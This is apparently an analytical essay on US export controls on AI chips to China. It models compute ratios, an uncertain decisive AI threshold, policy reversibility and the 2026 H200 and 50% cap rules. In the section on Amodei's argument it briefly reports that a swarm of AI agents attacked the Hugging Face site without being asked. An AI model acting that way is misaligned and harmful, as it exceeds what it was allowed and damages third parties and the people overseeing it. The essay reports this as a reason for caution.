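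The effect of export controls depends heavily on which model is right. If experiments at full scale are essential, a shortage of chips would slow China's research both before and after it reached full RSI, but the United States would find it hard to gain a sudden lead. If small experiments are enough, the intelligence explosion could be fast, and China could have its own with the chips it already had. Controls would then have to delay China before *K*\*, because they would do much less afterwards. They would still have some effect, since automated researchers run on chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this use of compute separately, leaving aside the chips needed for training and experiments.

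The evidence from late 2026 shows faster progress but no explosion. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His company, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in the subject, though he was using the observation to argue for slowing down. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate from the same month was 9%, below the 15% required for self-sustaining acceleration. Both findings can be true, because AI can make research much faster while continued acceleration still depends on more chips and people. A better estimate would need figures that AI companies have not published, including how fast their software improves and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

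Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI might become extremely good at making AI software more efficient without improving as quickly at other work, including military work. In that case, an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory would have only a modest effect on national power.

Even broad superintelligence might not be decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that if a country used AI to hunt submarines or defend against missiles, rivals could thwart it with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. It also reports the view of others that spies would soon erase any advantage. Abiri likewise doubts that leads last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from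 9% to 2% in 13 months. But test scores bunch together as models approach the maximum, even if one country remains months ahead, so that figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

It is also unclear whether China is racing to reach superintelligence. Its companies are interested in RSI. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called RSI "a very plain idea". But jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously and not yet superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues agree that China doesn't appear bent on reaching superintelligence first, and they worry that American efforts to win could provoke China into racing. If China isn't racing, the United States needs a smaller lead than the table above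 implies, and trying to secure a larger one could make matters worse.

### Amodei's argument for slowing both countries

Amodei wants American companies to slow down before they reach full RSI. One reason is that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He thinks a more capable swarm could have caused catastrophic damage. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full RSI. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to develop the next one.

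If the United States slows down, it reaches *K*\* later, so *t*₁ moves towards *t*₂ and its lead shrinks. Rhodium Group argues that if full RSI is dangerous enough to justify a speed limit, the United States can accept one only if China slows down too. Amodei therefore wants to negotiate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". In September, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

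Amodei's position is somewhat less absolute than Rhodium's version of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises it as saying that the United States already has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. The essay supports the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, three bills that would tighten controls.

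Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Halving China's compute would delay China by 3.6 months if growth is tenfold a year, and by 2.1 months if it is 50-fold. If *K*\* is the automation of AI research, one halving would roughly offset the delay from the waiting period. If *K*\* is nearer to the automation of office work, two or more halvings would be needed at the faster growth rate. Rhodium Group estimates that robust enforcement could achieve about one halving in 2027.

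Anthropic's voluntary steps cause much shorter delays. The company delayed a training run by six weeks, but in Lifland's model this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. The company is also trying a 14-day waiting period, which would delay automated AI research by about two weeks if it kept to it throughout.

Parrack thinks the United States can slow down because its real advantage is compute, not the few months between its best models and China's. If a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese rival, it might do research 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. It could therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety, then match China's pace with a fraction of its chips. This argument supports Amodei's plan but makes it depend even more on the controls, because a smaller compute ratio would reduce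 both the lead and the ability to rebuild it. A slower pace would also leave more time to protect American models from theft, and without that protection the lead may not exist.

Lifland doubts that controls could gain enough time. He thinks making superintelligence safe will probably take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows. The arithmetic supports this doubt, since at tenfold annual growth a five-year lead would require a compute ratio of 100,000. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard for an agreement with China. He would have the United States resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing, while slowing China by other means.

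He and Amodei disagree about what lies beyond *K*\*. In the threshold model so far, the first country to cross *K*\* gains an advantage of *J*. If it can't control its AI, *J* is negative for everyone, including the winner. Rendall and colleagues consider this the new danger of an AI race, in addition to the older dangers of being overtaken and starting a war. A larger American lead then helps only if American companies use it to slow down, but competition among them could use up the lead instead.

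It is also hard to persuade Beijing to accept controls and cooperation together. Stan quotes China's commerce ministry calling the September essay further proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. His objection is reasonable, because China has little reason to join a slowdown that keeps it in second place. Washington could still use the controls to bargain for an agreement, but only if it were willing to relax them.

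### If superintelligence is not imminent

The threshold argument for strict controls is much weaker if AI is nowhere near a threshold. Brookings' commentary *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (26 February 2026) uses this point to defend selling China more advanced chips. It starts from a question Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman had asked in Foreign Affairs the month before, whether AI progress will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. They wanted controls at every layer of the chip supply chain if China was racing towards an achievable superintelligence.

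The commentary accepts that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence had been close and had required the best chips, which only the United States had. A delay of a few years could have given American companies a permanent advantage. Without that prospect, it argues, strict controls shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese competitors. It adds that the controls had not worked very well anyway, since DeepSeek and Alibaba built strong models despite them and Zhipu produced GLM-5 using only Chinese chips.

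The conditional part of the argument is mostly sound. Without a threshold in reach, the United States has no reason to seek the largest lead it can enforce, but it may still have a reason to seek a moderate one, as in the smooth model. The commentary therefore moves too quickly from rejecting the toughest controls to favoring looser ones.

Any claim that the threshold is "imminent" should also give a date. Chips sold to China in 2026 could matter if AI reached *K*\* in 2029, but they would be out of use long before 2040. A factory equipped with chipmaking tools in 2026, however, could still be producing new chips long after the first ones were obsolete. As the threshold gets more distant, the case against selling chips therefore weakens sooner than the case against selling tools. *K*\* also need not be superintelligence, since a narrower system could be enough for a cyberweapon.

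The factual premise was that AI progress had levelled off. According to the commentary, scaling seemed to have "hit a wall", future gains would come from useful applications, and the leading language models were becoming commodities. But Epoch's index was still rising steadily at the time, and Claude Fable 5.2's record in November suggests that the pace may have increased since. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written in June, says that in four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

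The commentary was close to the truth on one point, since developers had stopped relying mainly on larger training runs. But capability kept rising because other improvements, particularly in software, made up the difference. If there is a threshold, this is a reason to expect developers to reach *K*\* sooner than training compute alone would suggest.

Because the premise fails, the commentary loses its main reason for relaxing the controls, though this does not establish that superintelligence is imminent. Progress can be fast without reaching the point at which AI research sustains its own acceleration, and Cunningham and colleagues' estimate suggests that it had not reached that point by September 2026. The commentary's doubt about whether the controls work remains. This objection is more serious in a threshold model than in a smooth one, because a Chinese laboratory that can assemble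 one sufficiently large cluster may reach *K*\* on time, however far behind the rest of the country is.

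## What should controls aim for if the threshold may not exist or cannot be located?

If AI has a decisive threshold but nobody knows where it is, any increase in the US lead raises the chance that the United States is past it while China is not. The expected value of the lead then grows smoothly with the ratio of US to Chinese compute, even if a threshold certainly exists. This is the best argument for keeping a general lead over China. It is weaker if China can copy American models quickly, or if there may be no threshold at all. How strict the controls should be also depends on whether it is easier to correct selling too many chips or selling too few.

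### Why an unlocated threshold gives smooth returns

Let *E*\* be the effective compute a country needs to reach the decisive threshold *K*\*. Suppose officials know only that *E*\* lies somewhere in a range *W* orders of magnitude wide (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), and they think it equally likely to be anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale. If both countries' effective compute is within the range, the United States alone has crossed the threshold whenever *E*\* falls between the two. On this scale the distance between the countries is log₁₀(*R*), so

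chance that only the United States has crossed = log₁₀(*R*) / *W*

Over four orders of magnitude, a ratio of 10 gives a chance of 25%, and a ratio of 5 gives 17%.

If being alone past the threshold is worth *J*, the expected advantage is *J* × log₁₀(*R*) / *W*. As in the smooth model, each doubling of the ratio adds a fixed amount, which is 7.5% of *J* when *W* is 4. The rule for the best ratio therefore still applies. If the jump is worth about $920 billion a year and the threshold could be anywhere within four orders of magnitude, the best ratio is 10, the same as in the earlier smooth example. The expected advantage changes smoothly with the ratio, but at any given moment the United States will have either all of *J* or none of it.

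The logarithmic scale is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because it gives each factor of ten the same chance of containing *E*\*. If every number between 1 and 10,000 units were equally likely instead, there would be a 90% chance that *E*\* is above 1,000, which is a strong conclusion to draw from ignorance.

The growth rate of compute doesn't change the 25%, only how long it applies. Suppose the range starts at today's American level, since nobody seems to have crossed *K*\* yet. With a ratio of 10 and tenfold annual growth, the chance rises from zero to 25% over the first year and stays there until the United States reaches the top of the range after four years. It then falls to zero over the fifth year, by the end of which China has reached the top too.

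All this assumes that the advantage lasts only until China arrives. If the first country to cross can make its lead permanent, the location of the threshold matters much less, because a constant ratio gives the same lead in months wherever the threshold is. But officials don't know *m*, the number of months they need. If *m* is equally likely to be anything up to 24 months, a 12-month lead has a 50% chance of being long enough, and an 8.4-month lead 35%. The chance is proportional to the lead in months, and so again to the logarithm of the ratio.

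### What today's ratios imply

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated how chip sales to China would change the American advantage in AI compute produced in 2026. With no exports to China and no smuggling, the advantage would be 21- to 49-fold. Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 would shrink it to between 1.2- and 6.7-fold, depending partly on Chinese demand. These figures cover one year's production, so the ratio of total compute stocks would change more slowly.

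Estimates of the total are uncertain too. The national shares in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* imply a ratio of US to Chinese computing power of about 7. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply, including chips that Chinese companies rent through the cloud, at the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. It puts the world total at 20 million. If the United States had 72% of that total, its share in Epoch's figures, the ratio would be between 3 and 8.

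The compute ratio between the largest projects may be smaller still. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a commentary on a scenario by AI forecasters, explains why they expected a fivefold American advantage to give a lead of only three to six months. Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI had 5 to 10%, while in the scenario China gathers 10% of the world's compute in a single national project.

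| Basis for the ratio | Compute ratio | Chance that only the United States has crossed (*W* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, 2026 production with no exports or smuggling | 21 to 49 | 33% to 42% |
| IFP, 2026 production with unrestricted H200 sales | 1.2 to 6.7 | 2% to 21% |
| Epoch AI, national totals | 7.2 | 21% |
| ChinaTalk's range, with a 72% American share | 3 to 8 | 12% to 23% |
| Google against AI Futures Project's Chinese national project | 1.5 | 4% |

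Unrestricted H200 sales would therefore be a serious loss to someone who believes a threshold exists but doesn't know where it is. However, China could shrink the American advantage about as much as those sales would by pooling the compute it already has.

### When some locations are more likely than others

The formula assumes the threshold is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude of compute, but few people's beliefs are that even. In general, the chance that only the United States has crossed the threshold is the probability a person assigns to it lying between the two countries' levels of compute. The table looks a year ahead, assuming that compute grows tenfold in both countries and that the United States has ten times as much as China. By then Chinese compute has reached today's American level, and American compute is ten times higher. The table compares this case with one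 in which China has twice as much compute.

| Belief about *E*\* | Chance at a ratio of 10 | Chance at a ratio of 5 | Loss from halving the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over the next four orders of magnitude | 25% | 17.5% | 7.5 points |
| 60% likely to be in the next order of magnitude | 60% | 41.9% | 18.1 points |
| 5% likely to be in the next order of magnitude | 5% | 3.5% | 1.5 points |
| Even, but with a 50% chance that no threshold exists | 12.5% | 8.7% | 3.8 points |

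An official who expects the threshold soon has good reason to be strict now, because halving the ratio does 12 times as much harm as it does for an official who thinks the threshold is probably far away. The second official might prefer to sell chips and keep Chinese companies dependent on them, so that a later cutoff would hurt more. Doubt about whether a threshold exists reduces the benefit of protecting the lead but doesn't eliminate it. If the lead also has some value that rises smoothly with its size, an official should add the two benefits together instead of choosing between the models.

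Forecasters who study the same evidence can disagree widely about the probability. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asks whether developers using 2020 methods would have built AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution if they had had a trillion times more compute. He put the chance at 90%, while a forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra implied about 50%. He estimated that raising the probability from 50% to 80% moved the expected date of such AI about ten years earlier.

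Someone might also believe that the threshold lies in a narrow range far above today's frontier. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if scaling laws continue to hold, though he doesn't treat this as a given. If computing power grows tenfold a year, this would put the threshold three to five orders of magnitude above today's frontier. A ratio of 10 would then give the leader no advantage for three years, and a 50% chance of being the only one past the threshold a year later. Someone with this belief should care more about the ratio in 2030 than in 2027.

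### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government, proposed a way to plan under this uncertainty in their January 2026 Foreign Affairs article, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off at a "bounded and jagged" stage, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

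| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China racing | What they recommend on export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Tighten every layer of the chip supply chain as far as enforcement allows |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Nothing specific; protect compute, model weights and talent |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Useless if China has its own chips; otherwise a way to buy time |
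| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Nothing specific; use a brief lead to block rivals or build defences |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Keep slowing China, but don't hinder the spread of American AI abroad |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Nothing specific; keep critical technology at home |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Little benefit, and possible harm to the spread of American AI |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Nothing specific; spread American and allied systems |

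Sullivan and Feldman discuss export controls explicitly only in the worlds where China is racing. There, ease of catching up affects their advice at least as much as superintelligence does. Without superintelligence, controls remain valuable as long as catching up is hard (World 5). With superintelligence but easy catch-up, controls can at best delay China (World 3). The case for looser controls that Brookings published therefore depends on both of its premises, that superintelligence isn't close and that Chinese companies can build strong models despite the controls. If only the first were true and China were racing, the United States would be in World 5, where Sullivan and Feldman would keep the controls.

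Sullivan and Feldman want officials to choose the world they think most likely and test each policy against it. Officials should then hedge against the worst worlds, especially World 1, even if they consider them unlikely. That means preferring policies that work in several worlds or that the government can reverse.

The yes-or-no questions are too coarse for setting a compute ratio. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that each could be a spectrum, but whether catching up is "hard" also depends on how long the United States needs to exploit its lead. A four-month lag makes catching up hard if the United States needs one month, and easy if it needs a year. The question about superintelligence also leaves out narrower thresholds. If AI levelled off but could still find nuclear submarines, the United States might want World 1's controls in what the framework counts as World 5.

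The three answers also affect one another. If superintelligence has a 40% chance of being achievable and the other two questions are each 50-50, World 1 has a 10% chance, provided the questions are independent. If China would race in 80% of the cases where superintelligence was achievable, World 1's chance would rise to 16%. American policy also affects these probabilities. Sullivan and Feldman note that export controls can make catching up harder, and that China's decision to race depends partly on how hard it thinks catching up will be.

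A few months later, Sullivan (2026) took a firmer line in *The Tech High Ground*. He wrote that the contest with China "has no end date", which fits the worlds without superintelligence better than World 1. Yet he also described looser chip controls as giving up one of America's most decisive advantages, which follows only if catching up is hard.

### How much easy catch-up reduces the benefit

If distillation and theft narrow China's gap by a factor of *k*, the ratio falls to *R*/*k*, and the chance that only the United States has crossed the threshold is log₁₀(*R*/*k*) / *W*. With *R* = 10, *W* = 4 and *k* = 3, copying lowers that chance from 25% to 13%. Spreading the threshold's possible locations over eight orders of magnitude instead of four would lower it about as much. Officials who argue about where the threshold is should therefore pay as much attention to how fast China can copy.

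Sullivan and Feldman point out in World 3 that it also matters why copying is easy. If China makes enough good chips of its own, *R* falls and restrictions on American chips can't restore it. If Chinese companies learn from American models instead, *R* stays the same and they still need chips to run what they have copied. A four-month lag could therefore mean either that chip controls are useless or that the United States should keep them and also protect its models.

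Events in late 2026 may help distinguish between these explanations. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that a new US government rule restricts rented chips and that American AI companies are trying to stop distillation, both of which Chinese developers have long relied on. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

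If compute grows 50-fold a year, an increase in China's lag from four months to nine would be equivalent to the compute ratio rising from 3.7 to 19. The chance that only the United States had crossed the threshold would rise from 14% to 32%. If the lag stayed near four months despite the crackdown, rented chips and distillation could not have been the main reasons China kept up. Chinese developers need months to train new models, so the crackdown's effect on the lag is unlikely to be clear before 2027.

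### Why allies may cooperate less

If the threshold can't be located, Washington has a stronger case for a lead but may find it harder to get help from others. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied a similar problem using a game played by 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy counters for the group and lost about €15 if the group bought too few. When the groups knew they needed 150 counters, 18 out of 20 succeeded. When a spinning wheel would later set the number between 100 and 200, the average group bought fewer than 80, and 16 out of 20 bought too few to have any chance of success.

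Uncertainty about the target weakened each student's incentive to contribute. One missing counter could cost each student €15 when the target was known. When it was unknown, an extra counter above 100 cost €1 and reduced the buyer's own expected loss by only 15 cents. The group still gained from the purchase, but each student was better off leaving it to someone else.

Allies that make chipmaking tools face a similar choice. ASML, the leading Dutch toolmaker, made 29% of its 2023 sales in China, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. If everyone knew that a ratio of 10 was enough and 9 was useless, the Netherlands would have a strong reason not to be the country that broke the controls. If a slightly smaller ratio only slightly lowers the chance of success, the Netherlands has more reason to keep selling. The comparison with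 the students is imperfect because they played once and could not punish each other, whereas the United States can pressure its allies.

Narrowing the range in which the threshold might lie could help even if nobody finds its exact location. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) sets out a theory in which cooperation fails while uncertainty about the tipping point is large and succeeds once that uncertainty falls below a certain level.

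### When strict controls become the better bet

Choosing between two policies does not require knowing the exact probability that the threshold is near. Suppose the threshold is either near or, if not, distant or nonexistent. "Near" means that a country will reach it while chips sold today are still in use. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the United States.

| Policy | Threshold is near | No threshold is near |
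|---|---|---|
| Strict controls | 100 | 10 |
| Loose controls | 40 | 30 |

Strict controls gain 60 points if the threshold is near and lose 20 if it isn't. If *p* is the probability that it is near, strict controls are better when

60 × *p* > 20 × (1 − *p*), and therefore *p* > 25%

Suppose an official thinks the threshold is equally likely to fall in any of 12 orders of magnitude of compute, and expects compute to rise through the first four while today's chips are in use. The probability that the threshold lies within that rise is then 33%, and strict controls are the better choice. If the official also thinks there is an even chance that no threshold exists, the probability drops to 17%, and loose controls are better.

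This calculation assumes that the government can't change its policy. If it later learns which case it is in and switches, it recovers part of what it would have lost.

| What the government can recover | Loss if strict controls were wrong | Loss if loose controls were wrong | Strict controls are better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Half of either loss | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Three quarters of the loss from strict controls | 5 | 60 | 8% |
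| Three quarters of the loss from loose controls | 20 | 15 | 57% |

Reversibility makes no difference if both mistakes are equally easy to correct, but if only one is easy to correct, reversibility can matter more than a large disagreement about probabilities. An official who puts the chance of a near threshold at 17% should choose strict controls in the third case and loose controls in the fourth.

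Sullivan's view is close to the third case. He argues that China's leaders had made a domestic chip industry a top priority before the controls existed, which suggests that strict controls do little lasting harm. The International Center for Law & Economics is closer to the fourth, warning that if transformative AI takes a decade or more, controls will speed up China's self-sufficiency and cost American companies revenue. Sullivan's evidence shows that China already wanted its own chips, but controls could still help Huawei by giving it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

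A mistaken chip sale is also easier to correct than a mistaken sale of a chipmaking tool, because the chip goes out of date much sooner. Strict controls on tools are therefore justified at a lower probability that a threshold is near than strict controls on chips are.

Officials can correct loose controls only if they get enough warning. Chinese companies may need one to two years to install new chips and train a model on them, so a ban would take about that long to affect their best models. At tenfold growth a year, the warning would have to come one to two orders of magnitude before *E*\*.

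This delay is also relevant to *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*. The post argues that chip policy comes too late if powerful AI is near, and that if it is distant, whoever gets the most benefit from AI will win. Those cases leave out a third, in which AI becomes decisive a few years from now and chips sold today help determine who gets there first. After discussion in the comments, the author accepted that export controls, unlike chip production policy, would probably matter.

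### Which observations should change these beliefs

The clearest sign that a threshold is near would be AI that speeds up its own development. A rise in Cunningham and colleagues' estimate from 9% to near 15%, the level required for self-sustaining acceleration, would be a strong reason to tighten controls. A sudden improvement in a single dangerous skill, such as attacking power grids, would also be a strong reason, even if the broad index kept its steady pace.

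Failing to find a threshold is also evidence, but it is harder to interpret. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a threshold lies in the next four orders of magnitude of compute, and that it is equally likely to be in each. If compute rises by two orders of magnitude and nothing happens, that 50% should fall to 33%. Yet the chance that the threshold lies in the very next order of magnitude rises from 12.5% to 17%, because there are fewer places left for it to be. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, used a different kind of distribution in a report on when human-level AI might arrive, one in which each failure makes success at the next step less likely. Years without a jump could therefore make an official more or less worried about the next year, depending on which distribution they started with.

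China's own chip production matters directly in World 3. Huawei's output of AI compute is already tiny beside Nvidia's, and Epoch AI estimates that it could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. If that percentage rose, American controls would be losing their effect. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If better enforcement had kept those chips out, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would be 1.5 times as high, adding about four percentage points to the chance that only the United States had crossed the threshold.

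It is harder to tell whether China is racing. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, and China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. This suggests that China isn't yet keeping pace, but the reason may be a shortage of chips and money more than a lack of ambition. Nor would a very large Chinese training run prove that China is racing. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that even a China focused on adoption might occasionally build a large model, partly to keep the United States preoccupied with the frontier.

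## What do the chip rules since 2025 hold fixed?

Since May 2025, the United States has stopped seeking the largest possible lead in every kind of chip and has adopted rules that each fix a different quantity. One limits how powerful the chips China buys may be, another limits how many it may buy, and a third limits how much compute Chinese companies may rent from data centres abroad. No rule in force fixes the compute ratio, although most arguments for a lead depend on it. Two proposals would fix it, but estimates of the ratio differ so much that officials applying either proposal might approve half a million chips or none. By late 2026, China's import restrictions were doing more to keep Nvidia's H200 out of the country than any American limit.

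### From the "fourth best" chip to the H200

The second Trump administration began by loosening the rules. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Framework, the Biden administration's system of national quotas, and promised a replacement. According to Morrison Foerster, companies were unsure which parts of the framework still applied until BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

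Policy on individual chips was also changing. Early in 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China, and in July it assured Nvidia that it would grant the licences. The Hill's *Top Republican on House China panel questions reversal of Nvidia chip curbs* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, tied the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare earths and stressed that Beijing was getting only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. On 8 December, President Trump went much further, saying Chinese customers could buy the H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra.

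BIS carried out that decision in January 2026, when it began to review H200 applications case by case. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, and that shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips for China have to pass through the United States. An independent laboratory tests a sample of them there, and the US government collects a 25% import duty.

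The table sets out the main designs among these rules and the proposals made in response.

| Design | What it holds fixed | Example | Beliefs that would justify it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hardware limit | Performance of the best chip China may buy | TPP of 21,000 in the January 2026 rule | A threshold that only better chips can reach | Buyers can use more chips |
| Months behind the US frontier | Age of the best chip China may buy | A reported plan to sell chips 18 months old | Smooth returns and costly controls | The limit rises even if Chinese chips don't improve |
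| Peg to Chinese chips | Quality of US exports relative to China's own chips | Moolenaar's "rolling technical threshold" | Either model, if a cap on numbers goes with it | Chips differ in several ways at once |
| Share of US sales | Chinese purchases per American purchase | The 50% cap in the January 2026 rule | Smooth returns and a low best ratio | The compute ratio can fall towards 2 |
| Target compute ratio | US compute divided by China's | Proposals for 8 or 9 to 1 and for 10 to 1 | Smooth returns, or a threshold nobody can locate | Estimates of the ratio are too uncertain |
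| Remote access limit | Compute that Chinese companies rent from one data centre | 12,000,000 TPP in the November 2026 rule | A threshold that one large training run can reach | Small rentals add up, and owners can hide |
| Control on models | Who may use a particular capability | The June 2026 letter to Anthropic | An absolute threshold | Rivals build their own models |

### Limits on the quality of each chip

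The January rule's limits on processing power and memory bandwidth are fixed numbers. BIS also restricted the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so Nvidia can't design a new chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the A800 and H20.

Developers of large AI models can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, so a fixed limit makes less sense than it would if a decisive capability required chips above it. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the policy change shrinks the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. On processing power alone, a buyer who once needed 24 permitted chips to match one of the best forbidden ones would now need four.

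China can already make chips above the older limit of 4,800 TPP, beyond which a chip needs a licence. According to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026), the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C. Since the H200's TPP is about 15,800, the 910C's must be about 12,000. The Stanford researchers of the 1990s would have called the limit indefensible if China could get as many chips like the 910C as it wanted. But Huawei can't make nearly enough of them, so the limit still restricts how many China has.

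Phillips-Robins and Tan, who study technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, think the administration is returning to the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned in 2022. The administration reportedly plans to sell China chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art". Lutnick also measured the gap to the best chips in his "fourth best" defence, but he counted products instead of months.

An 18-month lead in chips can mean a lead of only a few months in AI. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's best data centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, so a chip 18 months behind has about half the performance of the newest one. If Chinese companies bought as many chips as American ones, the American companies would get about twice as much computing power. That would put Chinese AI nearly four months behind if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or about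 two months behind if it grows 50-fold. If Chinese companies bought twice as many chips as American ones, there would be no lag.

Such a policy could still suit the smooth model if tighter limits were expensive, since it would keep a steady advantage in quality and leave Nvidia a market. But it ties the limit to how fast American chips improve, and Phillips-Robins and Tan point out that Huawei expects its chips to improve more slowly than Nvidia's. Each year, a chip 18 months behind the American frontier would therefore be further ahead of the best chips China could make, and selling it would help Chinese developers more.

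### A peg to the best chip China makes in volume

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), answered Lutnick in *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia China Review*. He argues that officials should compare the H20 with chips available in China in large numbers, and that its rank among American chips is irrelevant. He says the H20 "far surpasses" what China can make.

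His claim is only partly true. The H20's TPP is about a fifth of the 910C's, so Huawei's chip is much better at raw processing. The H20's advantages are its fast memory and Nvidia's ability to supply it in quantity.

In an August 2025 letter to Lutnick, Moolenaar proposed turning the comparison into a rule (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). His "rolling technical threshold" would let American companies sell chips no more than marginally better than the most advanced chip China makes at a commercially relevant scale. BIS would set the threshold from an annual intelligence assessment, using processing performance, performance density, connection speed and memory bandwidth. Phillips-Robins and Tan also want the limit to match chips widely available in China. They would ignore one-off prototypes, so that a Chinese company couldn't loosen the limit by building one.

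The peg follows the reasoning of the Stanford study, which set the lower bound for a limit at what the other side could get anyway. Selling China a small number of chips like those it already has helps it little under either model of returns. But China is short of chips. The Commerce Department projected that Huawei could make up to 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, so two million American chips of equal quality would equal ten years of output at that level. Both proposals therefore add a limit on China's total compute.

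Officials would also have to decide what "marginally better" means for a chip that is better in one respect and worse in another. The H20 has a fifth of the processing power of Huawei's best chip, so it would pass easily if only processing power counted. It might still fail because of its memory if exports had to stay close to Huawei's best on every measure. A single index might avoid this problem, but chip designers could exploit its weights, as Nvidia exploited the connection speed limit in 2022.

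The peg also depends on China buying what the United States offers. Moolenaar wants to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. But Beijing has since held up imports of the H200, which is a third more powerful than Huawei's best chip, and it would have even less reason to admit a chip that only matched Huawei's. Chinese companies short of compute might still want one, but they need their government's approval.

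### What the 50% cap does to the ratio

The January rule limits quantity as well as quality. To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must certify that total shipments of a product to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of shipments to customers for use in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires evidence that the exports won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed to make chips of similar or better quality for American users.

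If the cap covered all compute, it would steadily reduce the relative American lead. Suppose the United States starts with 10 units of compute and China with 1. In each round of sales the United States adds 2 units and China adds 1, the most the cap allows.

| Rounds of sales | US compute | Chinese compute | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 14 | 3 | 4.7 |
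| 3 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 20 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 30 | 11 | 2.7 |

After *n* rounds the ratio is 2 + 8/(*n* + 1). It approaches 2 without reaching it, and half the fall happens in the first round. The cap fixes the ratio of new purchases, and as those purchases accumulate, they outweigh the stocks each country started with.

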